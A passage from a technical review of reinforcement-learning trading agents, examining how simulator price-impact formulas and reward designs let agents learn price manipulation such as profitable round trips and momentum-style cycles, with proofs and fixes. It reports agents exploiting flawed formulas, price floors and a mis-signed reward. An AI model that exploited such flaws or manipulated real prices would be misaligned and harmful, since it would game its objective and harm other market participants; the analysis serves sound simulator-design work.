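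Abbade and Costa tried five standard training algorithms: A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3. The largest change was in an agent trained with TD3 at its default settings. Under the flat fee of 10 basis points, it replaced 19% of its portfolio every day and paid $200,000 a day in costs, which implies $200 million of daily trading. Under the Almgren–Chriss cost, it replaced 1% a day and paid $8,000. Its average order fell from 1% of a stock's daily volume to 0.2%. The two dollar figures come from different cost formulas, but the 19-fold fall in turnover explains most of the 25-fold fall in costs.

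The effect on performance was much less consistent. The table gives results on data that Abbade and Costa did not use for training. They chose the settings of the "tuned" agents with an automated search.

| Agent | Measure | Flat fee | Almgren–Chriss cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, TD3, untuned | Total return | 22% | 18% |
| Stock trading, TD3, tuned | Total return | 24% | 30% |
| Stock trading, PPO, tuned | Total return | 34% | 25% |
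| Portfolio weights, TD3 | Total return | 26% | 32% |
| Margin trading, PPO | Total return | 15% | 9% |
| Margin trading, DDPG | Sharpe ratio | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| Margin trading, SAC | Sharpe ratio | −0.5 | −1.2 |

An equal-weighted fund of the same index returned 19%, so the untuned TD3 agent went from beating it to trailing it slightly. Some of the lower returns came with lower risk. The tuned PPO agent's volatility fell from 19% to 15%, and its Sharpe ratio barely changed, from 1.06 to 1.03. But the SAC agent in margin trading placed smaller orders relative to market volume, yet paid about 10% more in costs and lost 7% a year instead of 3%. Each agent is trained and scored under its own cost formula, so the returns mix the effects of training and scoring. The test data cover roughly a year, which is short for judging trading strategies.

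The quadratic Almgren–Chriss cost did not reliably stop the agents from trading more as training went on. The untuned PPO agent's average order in the training data rose from 1% of daily volume to 2.4%, and its daily turnover rose from 2.2% to 7.9%. After tuning, its average order still grew, but only from 0.25% to 0.65% of daily volume. Abbade and Costa conclude that the choice of settings matters for controlling excessive trading as well as for returns.

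These agents can buy and then sell, so their available actions allow momentum ignition. But when trained on recorded prices, they could learn only to join a trend, not start one.

### Simulated traders who react

The order-book simulator of Espana and colleagues responds to the agent through changes in the flow of new orders. Their agent has to buy 25 units in ten minutes. Every 25 seconds it can do nothing, buy half of what is on offer at the best ask, or buy all of it. The reward at each step is

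reward = units bought × (initial midpoint − price paid) − units still unbought at the deadline

with the last term applied only at the end. There is no separate impact penalty. Over 20,000 test runs the average reward was −0.259, against −0.365 for equal trades, or a cost of about 1.0 cent per unit instead of 1.5.

A linear formula would not capture price impact in this simulator. The price tends to fall back after a trader buys everything at the best ask, but when the trader buys only half, the price does not move at first and then drifts upwards on average. An agent that could also sell would gain from this drift if the drift exceeded the spread. The simulator responds to a price change in the same way whether the agent or other orders caused it.

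Hafsi and Vittori use ABIDES, a simulator in which many separately programmed traders send orders to one order book. Their market has 1,000 noise traders, 102 traders who compare the price with an estimate of the asset's value, market makers who update their offers every second, and 12 momentum traders who follow recent price moves. The agent has 30 minutes to buy 20,000 shares. Each second it can buy nothing or 20, 40, 60 or 80 shares. Its reward is

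reward = shares bought × (P₀ − price paid) − 2 × depth consumed − 5 × shares unbought at the deadline

where P₀ is the price when the order arrived. Unlike Espana and colleagues, they charge explicitly for impact on top of the worse prices the agent already pays. They define depth only as what the market order consumes. If this meant the number of shares, the charge would be the same for every schedule that completes the order, and would teach the agent nothing about how to divide it. But the average penalty was zero for equal trades and above zero for the agent, so the term probably counts the price levels that an order clears.

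Hafsi and Vittori used a normalized scale on which zero means buying at the arrival price and higher is better. The agent scored 0.0002, and equal trades scored −0.032. They then varied the number of momentum traders.

| Momentum traders | Agent's score | Equal trades | Share of the 30 minutes the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.022 | −0.028 | 92% |
| 12 | 0.0002 | −0.032 | 63% |
| 24 | 0.004 | −0.049 | 51% |

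Equal trades became more expensive with more momentum traders, as one would expect if they were buying alongside the slow buyer. The agent finished sooner and avoided that cost. But the evidence is thin, because with 24 momentum traders, a simple policy that usually waited and otherwise bought a random amount scored 0.001, and the agent's lead over it was not statistically significant.

Hafsi and Vittori justify the penalty by arguing that any price move the agent causes works against it. This is true of their agent, which can only buy and so cannot profit from the 12 momentum traders.

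In most ABIDES markets the other traders follow fixed rules, but Cheridito and colleagues extended the simulator so that several participants learn at once. A liquidity trader has the same order and reward as in their fixed-impact check. The other participants come from Kyle's model: noise traders, an informed trader who knows the asset's value v, and up to 20 market makers.

They then tested a schedule that would be optimal if impact followed a fixed path taken from Kyle's model, but the learning market makers produced a different impact. Equal trades had a lower average shortfall than this schedule in all 12 settings when the other participants could use only simple linear rules, and in ten of the 12 when they could use more flexible rules.

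The flexible rules also led to something close to manipulation. The informed trader can buy or sell, and its reward is

reward = Σ shares bought × (v − price paid)

with sales counted as negative purchases. Selling below v loses money under this formula, but it can push the price down, and every share the trader then buys at the lower price earns more. With 20 market makers and a hidden order book, the informed trader drove the price towards the lowest level the simulator allowed, which was half of v. This happened whether trading opened above v or below it. Cheridito and colleagues describe the behaviour as exploiting predictable opponents and the limits on the price, and don't call it manipulation.

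The liquidity trader also benefited. In one of these settings, trading opened at 70% of v, and the liquidity trader waited to buy until the price reached the floor. Its shortfall was −28.6%, which equals the discount from 70% of v to the floor at 50%. Cheridito and colleagues had imposed the price limits only to keep the calculations stable.

This result is less alarming than it looks because of how the market makers earn money. Each profits by getting a better price than the market-wide average, so their rewards always add up to zero. As a group, they lose nothing when the price is far from the asset's value, so they have no shared reason to keep it close. Real market makers who sold an asset at half its value would lose a lot of money.

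### When an agent can learn to profit from reactions

An agent can learn a strategy like momentum ignition only if the market reacts to its trades and it can reverse them, and published systems rarely meet both conditions.

| System | Do other traders react to the agent? | Can the agent both buy and sell? |
|---|---|---|
| Micheli and Monod | No, the price follows a formula | No, it only sells |
| de Witt and Pakkanen | No, prices come from a record | No, each order has one direction |
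| Zaznov and colleagues | No, prices come from a record | No, it only sells |
| Abbade and Costa | No, prices come from a record | Yes |
| Espana and colleagues | Yes | No, it only buys |
| Hafsi and Vittori | Yes | No, it only buys |
| Cheridito and colleagues (informed trader) | Yes | Yes |

Letting the Hafsi–Vittori agent both buy and sell would be a small change, and it would supply the missing part. Before penalties, their reward for buying n shares at a price p₁ is n(P₀ − p₁), and they note that the sign reverses for a sale. Selling the same shares at p₂ would therefore earn n(p₂ − P₀). P₀ cancels when the two rewards are added, leaving n(p₂ − p₁), the full trading profit.

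In this reference's opening example, the agent made $400 on two trades. If each trade cleared ten price levels, a penalty of $2 per level would take only $40 of that profit. A penalty of $20 per level would take all of it, but it would also overcharge ordinary buyers, as the larger charge did in that example.

Replacing recorded prices with simulated traders who react to the agent's orders is usually an improvement, because it shows the agent more accurately what a large order will cost. But the agent can also profit from those reactions, and the reward automatically includes these profits. A more realistic simulator can therefore teach an agent to manipulate prices when a cruder one could not.

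A simulator that includes momentum traders but gives them no way to learn probably makes pushing the price look more profitable than it would be in a real market. Simulated traders with fixed rules will follow a false trend every time, however often they lose money on it. Real traders might notice and stop, or trade against the agent.

Training on recorded prices avoids the problem only while that training lasts. de Witt and Pakkanen suggest that trained agents could keep adapting to the results of live trades, and Micheli and Monod designed their algorithm to keep learning as market conditions change. Once an agent learns from a live market, its data include other traders' reactions to its orders. If it can also choose when to buy and sell, its reward will include whatever it earns from those reactions.

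## The argument that price impact makes manipulation unprofitable

An agent in the numerical market that buys 10,000 shares at once and then sells them at once loses $4,000. In 1991 the legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross made a similar point about real markets, and used it to argue that the law should not prohibit manipulation. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) explains their reasoning. A purchase raises the price if the market suspects that the buyer knows something. But the market should suspect the same when the buyer sells, so on average the sale pushes the price back to where it started. The trader has bought at the ask and sold at the bid, and so has lost money. Would-be manipulators learn this and stop, even without a legal ban.

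If that is right, a designer only has to charge an agent its true trading costs, and training will teach it not to manipulate.

Kyle's model supports the argument. Fischer Black conjectured in 1995 that a trader with no information could profit in that model by pretending to have some. Huberman and Stanzl prove him wrong in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004). The trader's purchases raise the price, but the sales lower it too much for the round trip to be profitable.

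### When a sale undoes less than the purchase did

Fischel and Ross assume that purchases and sales move the price equally. Suppose that in the numerical market a sale moves the price permanently by only half as much as a purchase of the same size. The agent buys 10,000 shares at an average midpoint of $100.50, which lifts the price to $101, and sells them at an average midpoint of $100.75, gaining $2,500 before temporary costs. If it buys and sells the shares in one trade each, it pays $4,000 in temporary costs and loses $1,500. If it splits the purchase and the sale into ten trades each, it pays $400 and earns $2,100.

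Fox and colleagues describe three situations in which a trader could predict such an imbalance:

- Just before a company announces its earnings, market makers worry more about insiders and react strongly to orders. After the announcement they react less, so the trader can sell without pushing the price down as far.
- Many traders may have left stop-loss orders to buy if the price rises past a certain level. A manipulator's purchases set these off, and they push the price up further.
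- The order book may be thin on one side, so that purchases move the price a long way and sales do not.

The first is risky for the manipulator because real insiders may be trading in the opposite direction. For the other two, the manipulator must find the hidden orders, usually by sending small test trades. Fox and colleagues cite evidence that traders in commodity futures often send such trades.

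Other economists have looked for imbalances that arise without special circumstances. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, start from the fact that people often have to sell because they need cash, but can usually choose when to buy. Uninformed buyers therefore gather when they are less likely to meet an insider. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price more.

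Allen and Gale (1992) show that a trader with no information can profit just by buying and selling, even if everyone else is rational, as long as investors think the trader might be informed. Some large buyers do know that a share is undervalued, and investors can't tell them apart from a manipulator. Investors face the same uncertainty in Kyle's model, but there the manipulator loses money. To profit, the manipulator also needs the later sale to reverse only part of the price rise.

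Robert Jarrow's reply bears more directly on trading agents. His *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes* (1992) shows that, under reasonable assumptions about prices, a trader large enough to move them can make a riskless profit, and gives conditions that rule this out. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) explains that one way to make such a profit is through price momentum, where a rise caused by the trader's purchase today tends to raise later prices too. In the numerical market, a further rise of 40 cents between the purchase and the sale would cover the $4,000 cost of the round trip. If the agent split each side into ten trades, a rise of four cents would be enough.

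Aggarwal and Wu also collected 142 manipulation cases from SEC enforcement records between 1990 and 2001. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, and fell afterwards, the opposite of what Fischel and Ross would predict. But the sample contains only people the SEC pursued, and most of them had also spread rumours or made wash trades (trades with themselves that create a false appearance of activity). The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often buying and selling alone would have been profitable.

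One episode in their paper did involve only trading. On 2 August 2004, Citigroup sold €11 billion of European government bonds within two minutes on MTS, an electronic market whose rules required dealers to keep quoting prices within narrow spreads. The dealers could not lower their bids quickly enough. Citigroup later bought back €4 billion of the bonds and made €15 million.

### Why permanent impact has to be linear

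Whether a round trip can be profitable in a simulator depends on its impact formula. Huberman and Stanzl consider a trader who knows nothing about the asset's value but knows exactly how orders move prices. They show that if permanent impact follows the same rule at all times, and the trader can make enough trades of any size, the only rule that excludes profitable round trips is one that makes the permanent price change proportional to the number of shares traded. Temporary impact can take many other forms without making round trips profitable.

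The main step of the proof is to buy at one speed and sell at another. Let f(n) be the permanent price change from a trade of n shares, and suppose a sale lowers the price by as much as an equal purchase raises it. If f is not a straight line, some trade size a moves the price more per share than some other size b. The agent buys Q shares in trades of size a and then sells them in trades of size b. The price rises by Q × f(a)/a and falls by Q × f(b)/b. If each trade pays half of its own impact, the average purchase takes place halfway up the rise and the average sale halfway down the fall, so

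profit before temporary costs = ½Q² × [f(a)/a − f(b)/b]

The bracket is positive. Since the trade sizes stay the same, temporary costs grow in proportion to Q, while this profit grows with Q². A large enough round trip therefore always makes money. Huberman and Stanzl use the same comparison to show that purchases and sales of equal size must move the price equally, which is the assumption Fischel and Ross needed.

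The numerical market can instead use a square-root rule for permanent impact, under which a trade of 10,000 shares moves the price by $1 and a trade of 2,500 moves it by 50 cents. An agent buys 10,000 shares in four trades of 2,500, which lifts the price from $100 to $102 at an average midpoint of $101. It then sells them all at once. The price falls only to $101, and the average midpoint for the sale is $101.50. The agent gains $5,000, pays $2,500 in temporary costs and keeps $2,500.

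If a designer responded by making κ five times larger, temporary costs would rise to $12,500 and the round trip would lose $7,500. But the agent could make 12 purchases of 2,500 shares and three sales of 10,000. Its gain would be $45,000 and its temporary costs $37,500, leaving a profit of $7,500. A higher charge only increases the size at which the trade becomes profitable. A limit on the agent's position could prevent the manipulation, because the theorem relies on the trader being able to keep increasing the trade's size. An agent trained on a nonlinear formula in 2026 found a profitable round trip.

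The rule also has to stay reasonably constant over time. In Huberman and Stanzl's three-trade example, each share bought in the first two trades raises the price by $1, but the third trade doesn't move it. The price starts at $10, and each trade executes at the price after its own impact. Buying one share costs $11, buying another costs $12, and selling both brings in $24, for a profit of $1. Buying q shares in each of the first two trades and selling them all in the third earns q² dollars. In general, if there is no separate temporary impact, preventing such profits requires that the market not become liquid too quickly. Fox and colleagues' earnings announcement is a realistic example of a market becoming liquid too quickly.

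These results are about models, and a profitable round trip in a model may just mean that the model is wrong. Huberman and Stanzl point out that several published estimates of price impact would allow manipulation if taken literally, and they suggest changing the estimates. But an agent in training will take any profit available in the simulator, even if the same trades would not be profitable in a real market.

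The theorem does not apply to Guéant's square-root curve because each trade's impact depends on how much the trader has already bought or sold. When the trader reverses, the price goes back down the same curve, so buying slowly and selling quickly gains nothing. Guéant attributes the curve to other participants, who notice the order, expect more volume and add their own, which makes later trades move the price less.

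A simulator that uses this method has to keep counting from the same starting position. Suppose it restarts the count with every new order, and the curve is again a square root that reaches $1 at 10,000 shares. An agent that buys 10,000 shares in four orders of 2,500 raises the price by $2, but selling them in one order lowers it by only $1. The round trip earns the agent $2,500 before temporary costs.

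### Permanent impact applied one step late

A linear formula can also make round trips profitable if the code executes each trade at the old price and adds its permanent impact only to the next price. A round trip then costs (κ − ½λ) times the sum of the squared trades, which is negative whenever κ is less than half of λ. This error produced the $6,000 profit described earlier, from buying and selling 10,000 shares in the numerical market.

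The profit grows with the square of the trade size. Doubling the number of shares raises it to $24,000, while splitting the original round trip into ten trades each way cuts it to $600. An agent in this simulator would therefore learn to trade in the largest blocks it can, which the impact cost was meant to prevent. Unlike in the nonlinear case, raising κ fixes this. Huberman and Stanzl prove that no round trip is profitable once κ is at least ½λ, or $0.50 per 10,000 shares here. The simpler fix is to charge each trade half of its own permanent impact, after which any positive κ is enough.

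A designer can check for the mistake before training by turning off the random price moves and running a few scripted round trips of different sizes. If any round trip makes money, the agent will make money the same way.

The same missing charge can arise in a model of a dark pool, a real type of trading venue that hides its resting orders. *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool* (2012) studies a trader who uses one alongside an ordinary exchange. In one version of the model, a trade in the dark pool permanently moves the exchange price, but the trader doesn't pay for that move. The cost formula then subtracts half the permanent coefficient times the sum of the squared dark-pool trades. The trader still pays temporary impact to reverse the position on the exchange, but pays less with more time. Round trips can therefore be profitable only if the time available exceeds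 twice the temporary coefficient divided by the permanent one.

### Impact that fades

A linear rule for permanent impact does not cover the part of impact that fades, which is most of what is measured. Jim Gatheral's *No-Dynamic-Arbitrage and Market Impact* (2010) examines that part. In the best-known case, trading at speed v moves the price by an amount proportional to v^δ, and the impact remaining after a time t is proportional to t^−γ. A δ of ½ gives a square-root response, and a larger γ makes the impact fade faster.

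An agent can exploit such a formula by buying slowly and selling in a burst. Suppose δ is ½ and the agent buys at a constant speed for the first 99% of the available time, then sells everything in the last 1%. The table compares two rates of fading, with amounts scaled so that impact costs the agent $1,000 while it is buying.

| | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of impact while buying | $1,000 | $1,000 |
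| Gain from selling at the raised price | $1,666 | $1,403 |
| Cost of the sale's own impact | $399 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $267 | −$597 |

Gatheral showed that this kind of round trip can make money whenever δ + γ is less than 1, because the cost of the sale's own impact then shrinks towards zero as the burst gets shorter. Market estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.5 and 0.5, add up to about 1, so it seemed possible that the square-root law and gradual fading could both hold, though only barely.

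Lee (2026) proved in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* that, with this kind of formula, profitable round trips exist for every γ between 0 and 1 unless δ is exactly 1, provided nothing else makes trading costly. In earlier proofs, the round trip was squeezed into such a short time that the impact hardly faded. That method fails here because t^−γ is a singular kernel, meaning that it becomes infinite as t approaches zero. In 2017 Gianbiagio Curato and colleagues had used a computer to find profitable round trips inside the region that Gatheral's condition allowed, but the general question remained open until Lee's proof.

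Lee's strategy moves the price by rapidly alternating between buying and selling, without building up a position. Suppose the price responds to the square root of trading speed, and the agent buys at speed 1 for four-fifths of each short interval and sells at speed 4 for the remaining fifth. It ends each interval with the shares it started with, but the average push on the price is (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4, so the price rises. As the intervals get shorter, the purchases and sales take place at nearly the same prices, and the cost of alternating falls to zero. An agent that buys a few shares beforehand can sell them at the higher price afterwards.

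This takes a finite and sometimes manageable number of trades. When δ and γ both equal ½, Lee gives a profitable schedule in which the agent sells slowly throughout and buys in 64 short bursts during the last 30% of the period. Checking only simple schedules would miss it, so the scripted test described above can reveal a bad formula, but a formula that passes may still allow profitable manipulation.

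Whether a larger penalty would help depends on its shape. With a square-root response, trading at a hundredth of the speed cuts the profit by a factor of 1,000 but cuts a quadratic cost, like Almgren and Chriss's temporary term, by a factor of 10,000. However large κ is, the agent can slow down until the profit exceeds the cost. A bid-ask spread stops small trades, but if there is no limit on speed, a fast enough version of the strategy earns more than the spread costs. Lee proves that a quadratic cost and a spread together can remove every profitable round trip when the response is concave, meaning it flattens as trading speeds up.

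The other repair is to take the square root last, after the fading rather than before it. The simulator gives each trade an effect proportional to its size, lets these effects fade, adds up what remains, and takes the square root of the total. Rapid purchases and sales that cancel out then leave the total almost unchanged. Lee proves that this version has no profitable round trips when effects fade as t^−γ, and that the same is true if the square root is replaced by any other curve that passes through zero and never slopes downwards.

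De Witt and Pakkanen's simulator applies a square root to calculate price impact, then makes that impact decay exponentially. Gatheral had already shown that this combination can be exploited when trading has no other cost. Their agent couldn't have exploited it, because it can only buy or only sell within each order. A designer who reused the formula for an agent that chooses its own positions would have to check that the other costs were enough to make exploiting it unprofitable.

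Some models that produce a square-root law without assuming it also avoid the problem. In *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2014), a trader who buys heavily and then starts selling faces a much larger impact from the sales than the usual formula for fading impact would predict. Itkin's *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) assumes that an order draws out hidden traders who take the other side. As long as the visible depth of the market stays constant, no round trip in this model has a negative expected cost, however long earlier trades continue to affect the market. In both models, the rest of the market resists a trader who pushes the price, and no other traders join the push.

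### What the theorems assume

In Huberman and Stanzl's model, other people's orders are random, average zero and don't depend on what the trader has just done. The trader's own orders move the price by a known rule, but don't move it further by prompting others to trade. Later work often makes the same assumption explicitly. *Strategic Index Reconstitution* (2026) models several traders competing around a change in the membership of a share index. To rule out price manipulation, it checks each trader's impact assuming that everyone else is inactive. This check can help find errors in the impact formula, but it can't show that a trader gains nothing by provoking the others.

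*A Model of Financial Market Control* (Ohashi, 2022) studies speculators who exploit momentum traders, who follow price moves, in a market with linear price impact. When momentum traders are present, only a very restricted set of linear pricing rules still prevents manipulation. The set becomes much larger if a body such as a central bank is ready to intervene, and in the equilibrium Ohashi describes, the threat is enough and the body never has to act. A later proposal extends the no-manipulation condition to count trades that others are forced to make.

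The theorems also assume that the trader's only income comes from trading the shares. Gastineau and Jarrow (1991), in *Large-Trader Impact and Market Regulation*, had already noted that derivatives give a large trader further ways to profit. Fox and colleagues explain that a trader with such an outside interest can profit even if sales move the price as much as purchases do. The round trip in shares can lose money every time, as Fischel and Ross said it would, and still be worth making if the derivative pays more than the shares lose.

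## An experiment in which an agent profited from a nonlinear impact formula

The linearity theorem implies that a simulator with nonlinear permanent impact can contain profitable round trips, but not that a learning agent will find one. In July 2026, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo tested whether an agent would. They trained it in an Almgren–Chriss market with a nonlinear permanent term, told it nothing about the formula, and required it to start and finish with no shares. At two of three levels of price noise, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit after paying its temporary impact in full.

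The agent did make a profit in the simulation, but it is less clear how much of the strategy it discovered, because the reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues describe is not the agent's profit.

### Buying slowly and selling quickly

The agent trades in 21 steps. Let v be the quantity it buys in a step, with sales counted as negative. Then

price paid = price before the trade + κv

next price = price before the trade ± λ|v|^0.1 + random move

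with a plus for purchases and a minus for sales. The values are κ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.0001, on a scale where the share starts at a price of 1, and quantities are in arbitrary units. The power of 0.1 means that size hardly matters to the permanent price change. A trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far, so many small purchases raise the price much more than a few large sales lower it.

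Tsaknaki and colleagues first work out the best round trip that uses only two speeds. The trader buys α units a step for n steps, then sells everything in equal amounts over the remaining m steps, at a speed of β = nα/m. Each purchase raises the price by λα^0.1. The average purchase takes place (n − 1)/2 of these rises above the starting price, and selling begins n rises above it. Each sale lowers the price by λβ^0.1, so the average sale takes place (m − 1)/2 of these falls below the peak. This gives

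gross gain = nα × [½(n + 1)λα^0.1 − ½(m − 1)λβ^0.1]

temporary cost = κ(nα² + mβ²)

For a given n, the gross gain grows with α^1.1 and the temporary cost with α², so a small enough trade makes money whenever the bracket is positive. At the most profitable speed, the trader keeps 45% of the gross gain after the temporary cost.

With these parameters, the best two-speed plan is to buy for 18 steps and sell for three.

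| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18 | 3 |
| Units per step | 0.184 | 1.10 |
| Permanent price change per step | +0.000084 | −0.000101 |
| Average price, before temporary impact | 1.00072 | 1.00142 |
| Total temporary cost | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

The trader sells six times as fast as it buys, but each sale moves the price only 1.2 times as far as each purchase. It gains about 0.0007 on each of 3.3 units, or 0.0023 in all. Temporary impact costs 0.0013, which leaves a profit of 0.0010.

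Each trade in this market executes before its own permanent impact. This convention can create false profits even in a linear model, but it is not the main source of the profit here. The same round trip would still earn about 0.0007 if each trade were also charged half of its own permanent impact. If permanent impact were linear with the same λ, the round trip would lose 0.0011.

### How the agent learns

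The agent learns with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) developed in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* for tasks such as controlling simulated robots. DDPG suits trading because it lets the agent choose any quantity instead of picking from a short list.

DDPG trains two neural networks. The actor chooses a trade based on the current state, and the critic estimates the total reward that will follow from a given trade in a given state. After each step, the program stores the state, trade, reward and next state in a memory, and it trains both networks on random batches from that memory. It moves the critic's estimate closer to the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows, and it adjusts the actor towards trades for which the critic estimates a higher total reward. During training, the program adds random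 noise to the actor's choices so that it tries trades it would not otherwise make.

The agent's only inputs were its holding, the current price and the step number. It trained for 500 episodes, each a single round trip. In early episodes it mixed purchases and sales. By the end of training it bought throughout the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last step, as the zero-holding rule required.

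### Profits at three levels of noise

Tsaknaki and colleagues then ran the learned strategy on 1,000 new price paths at each of three levels of volatility (σ, the standard deviation of the random price move in one step). They compared it with the best two-speed trade and the best schedule a numerical optimizer could find, both calculated from the true formula. A third comparison strategy used the correct form of the equations but estimated λ, κ and the power from simulated buy orders, each executed at a constant speed. The same optimizer then calculated its schedule from those estimates.

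The table gives the average profit per round trip. The t-statistic is that average divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For the rival that estimates the formula, Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times, so the percentage is the share of repetitions whose average differed significantly from zero.

| Strategy | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
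|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 0.0011 (t = 0.83) | 0.0005 (t = 2.34) | 0.0005 (t = 3.26) |
| Two-speed trade, formula known | 0.0032 (t = 0.70) | 0.0014 (t = 1.75) | 0.0013 (t = 2.39) |
| Optimizer, formula known | 0.0048 (t = 0.54) | 0.0025 (t = 1.58) | 0.0023 (t = 2.22) |
| Optimizer, formula estimated from 500 orders | −0.5942 (46%) | −0.2562 (34%) | −0.1071 (54%) |
| Optimizer, formula estimated from 5,000 orders | −0.4082 (33%) | 0.0001 (5%) | 0.0013 (36%) |

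At the highest volatility, no strategy made a statistically significant profit, but the opportunity was still there. The random moves average zero, so the two-speed trade has an expected profit of 0.0010 at any volatility. At the highest level, however, one round trip has a standard deviation of 0.14, so detecting that profit would take roughly 77,000 tests rather than 1,000. A real trader would have the same difficulty telling whether the strategy worked.

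At the two lower volatility levels, the agent has higher t-statistics than the strategies that know the formula, but it earns less. At σ = 0.003, its average profit is about a fifth of the optimizer's. The agent holds a much smaller position, so its results vary less. Even at the lowest volatility, it would lose money on about 46 of every 100 round trips.

Tsaknaki and colleagues emphasize that the agent did better than the rival that knew the form of the equations, except when volatility was low and the rival had 5,000 orders to learn from. But the rival was weak. At σ = 0.003 and with 500 orders, its estimates of the power averaged 0.79, with a standard error of 0.94, when the true value was 0.1. The optimizer then treated the estimates as exact. The rival's heavy losses probably come from samples that made trading look almost free, and it would have lost nothing if it had declined to trade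 on such poor estimates. The two also learned from different data, since the agent could experiment with round trips while the rival had only one-way orders.

### The reward had the wrong sign

The reward that Tsaknaki and colleagues give for each step is

reward = price × v − κv²

Since v is positive for a purchase, this formula credits the agent with the price when it buys and charges it the price when it sells. A real trader pays to buy and is paid to sell, so the cash flow should be −price × v − κv². Over the two-speed round trip above, the real cash flows add up to a profit of 0.0010, but the stated rewards add up to −0.0036. An agent that maximized the plain sum of the stated rewards would do better not to trade at all.

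The same formula is correct in an earlier paper by two of the three researchers, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying* (Macrì and Lillo, 2024). The agent in that paper could only sell, and v is the number of shares sold. Macrì and Lillo probably reused the formula in the new experiment without changing the sign.

Discounting may explain why the agent bought first anyway. Its algorithm reduces the value of each reward by 1% for every step of delay. Under the stated reward, buying one unit in the first step adds about 1 to the total, and selling it 20 steps later subtracts only 0.99^20, or about 0.82. This 0.18 difference is far larger than any profit from price impact, and it would give the agent a reason to buy early and sell late even if its trades did not move the price.

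Tsaknaki and colleagues noticed that the direction of trading depended on the reward. They explain this by considering a single step, where the stated reward is highest when v is positive, so the agent learns to buy. When they reversed the sign of the first term so that the reward matched the trader's real cash flow, the agent sold first and bought back at the end, in trades of about the same size. Both directions are equally profitable in this market because purchases and sales of the same size move the price by the same amount. The agent's choice of direction is therefore not evidence of whether it had found the source of the profit.

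The zero-holding rule explains the rapid sale. An agent that has bought for 20 steps has to sell everything in the last step, and that sale is the profitable half of the trade. A fixed schedule with no learning comes very close to the reported results. A trader that buys 0.048 units in each of the first 20 steps and then sells them all has an expected profit of about 0.00045, compared with the agent's 0.0005. Both have a standard deviation of 0.0051 at the lowest volatility, and the schedule also matches the agent's standard deviation at the other two volatility levels.

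The size of the purchases is harder to explain. Buying steadily for 20 steps makes money only below about 0.14 units a step. The one-step argument implies that the agent should buy more than 1,500 units, or as many as the actor network can order. Yet the agent's trades shrank during training and ended up in the profitable range. It may have learned something about the cost of impact, although the stated reward gives it little incentive to reduce a cost so small.

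The tests measured real cash, so the experiment shows that a trained agent completed a profitable round trip. It is weaker evidence that the agent found the trade by looking for profit. A better test would reward the agent with its actual cash flow, without discounting, and let it close its position at any time. It would also compare the agent with traders that buy steadily in random amounts, to show how much of the profit comes from the zero-holding rule alone.

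### Which costs would remove the profit

Charging more for temporary impact would make the trade smaller, but it would remain profitable however large κ became. The best two-speed profit falls to 43% of its original value if κ doubles and to 6% if κ is ten times as large.

A fixed charge per unit, such as half the bid-ask spread, is more effective because it does not shrink when the trader slows down. Above about 0.0003 per unit, no two-speed round trip in this market makes money. Real spreads can easily exceed that level. The average spread in the US orders that Almgren and colleagues studied was 0.14% of the price, so half of it would be 0.0007 on this scale. But the charge works only because the agent has just 21 steps. With 50 steps, a trader could raise the price far enough to cover even a charge of 0.0007.

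Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014), in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, had already seen a spread remove such profits in a market where impact fades. They searched for the cheapest way to buy a fixed quantity, and for one pair of parameters they found a schedule with a negative expected cost of −0.0029, which alternated short bursts of buying with long periods of slow selling. They then added a spread that would cost a steady buyer 10% as much as price impact did, and the lowest cost they could find rose to 0.0059. The new schedule still included some selling but no longer made money. They took the negative cost as proof that the impact formula was "mis-specified".

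The same judgement applies to the formula in the 2026 experiment. Almgren and colleagues estimated the power for permanent impact at 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10, so the experiment's value of 0.1 is about eight standard errors below that estimate. With a power of 0.891 and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed profit would be less than a billionth of what it is at 0.1. Some studies find low powers. Curato and colleagues cite one of New York Stock Exchange trades in which the power was 0.5 for small trades and 0.2 for large ones, but that study measured the immediate impact of single trades, which may fade.

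The simulated market also exaggerates permanent impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues based the highest volatility on Microsoft shares in April 2018, scaled to the length of an average order. They set λ and κ in proportion to that volatility, using ratios from Almgren and colleagues' averages. In those averages, an order permanently moved the price by 0.01%. The averages describe whole orders, but the experiment applies them at every step. A trader who buys half a unit in each of 21 steps therefore moves the simulated price by about 0.2%, 20 times as much.

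A designer who wants a nonlinear response to large orders can prevent this profit by using Guéant's curve, because the price moves back down the same curve when the trader sells.

### A market with no other traders

The price in the experiment is a formula plus random noise. No one concludes from the agent's purchases that the share is worth more, and no one loses the money the agent gains. When the agent sells quickly, the formula still gives it a price near the raised one. On a real exchange, somebody would have to choose to buy, and a sudden large sale would probably push the price down much further. An agent that used this strategy in a real market would probably lose money, although its trades would still move the price for everyone else.

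The impact formula can cause manipulation even in a simulator that includes other traders. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained an agent among 20,000 simulated traders who follow recent price moves, and it learned to push the price up and down in repeated cycles. In a simplified version of their equations, removing the followers reduced price swings only from 2.27% to 2.17%, but making price impact linear eliminated the cycles. An agent that seems to be exploiting other traders may therefore be profiting largely from the impact formula, which a designer can check by rerunning the simulation without those traders.

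## Momentum ignition and traders who follow price moves

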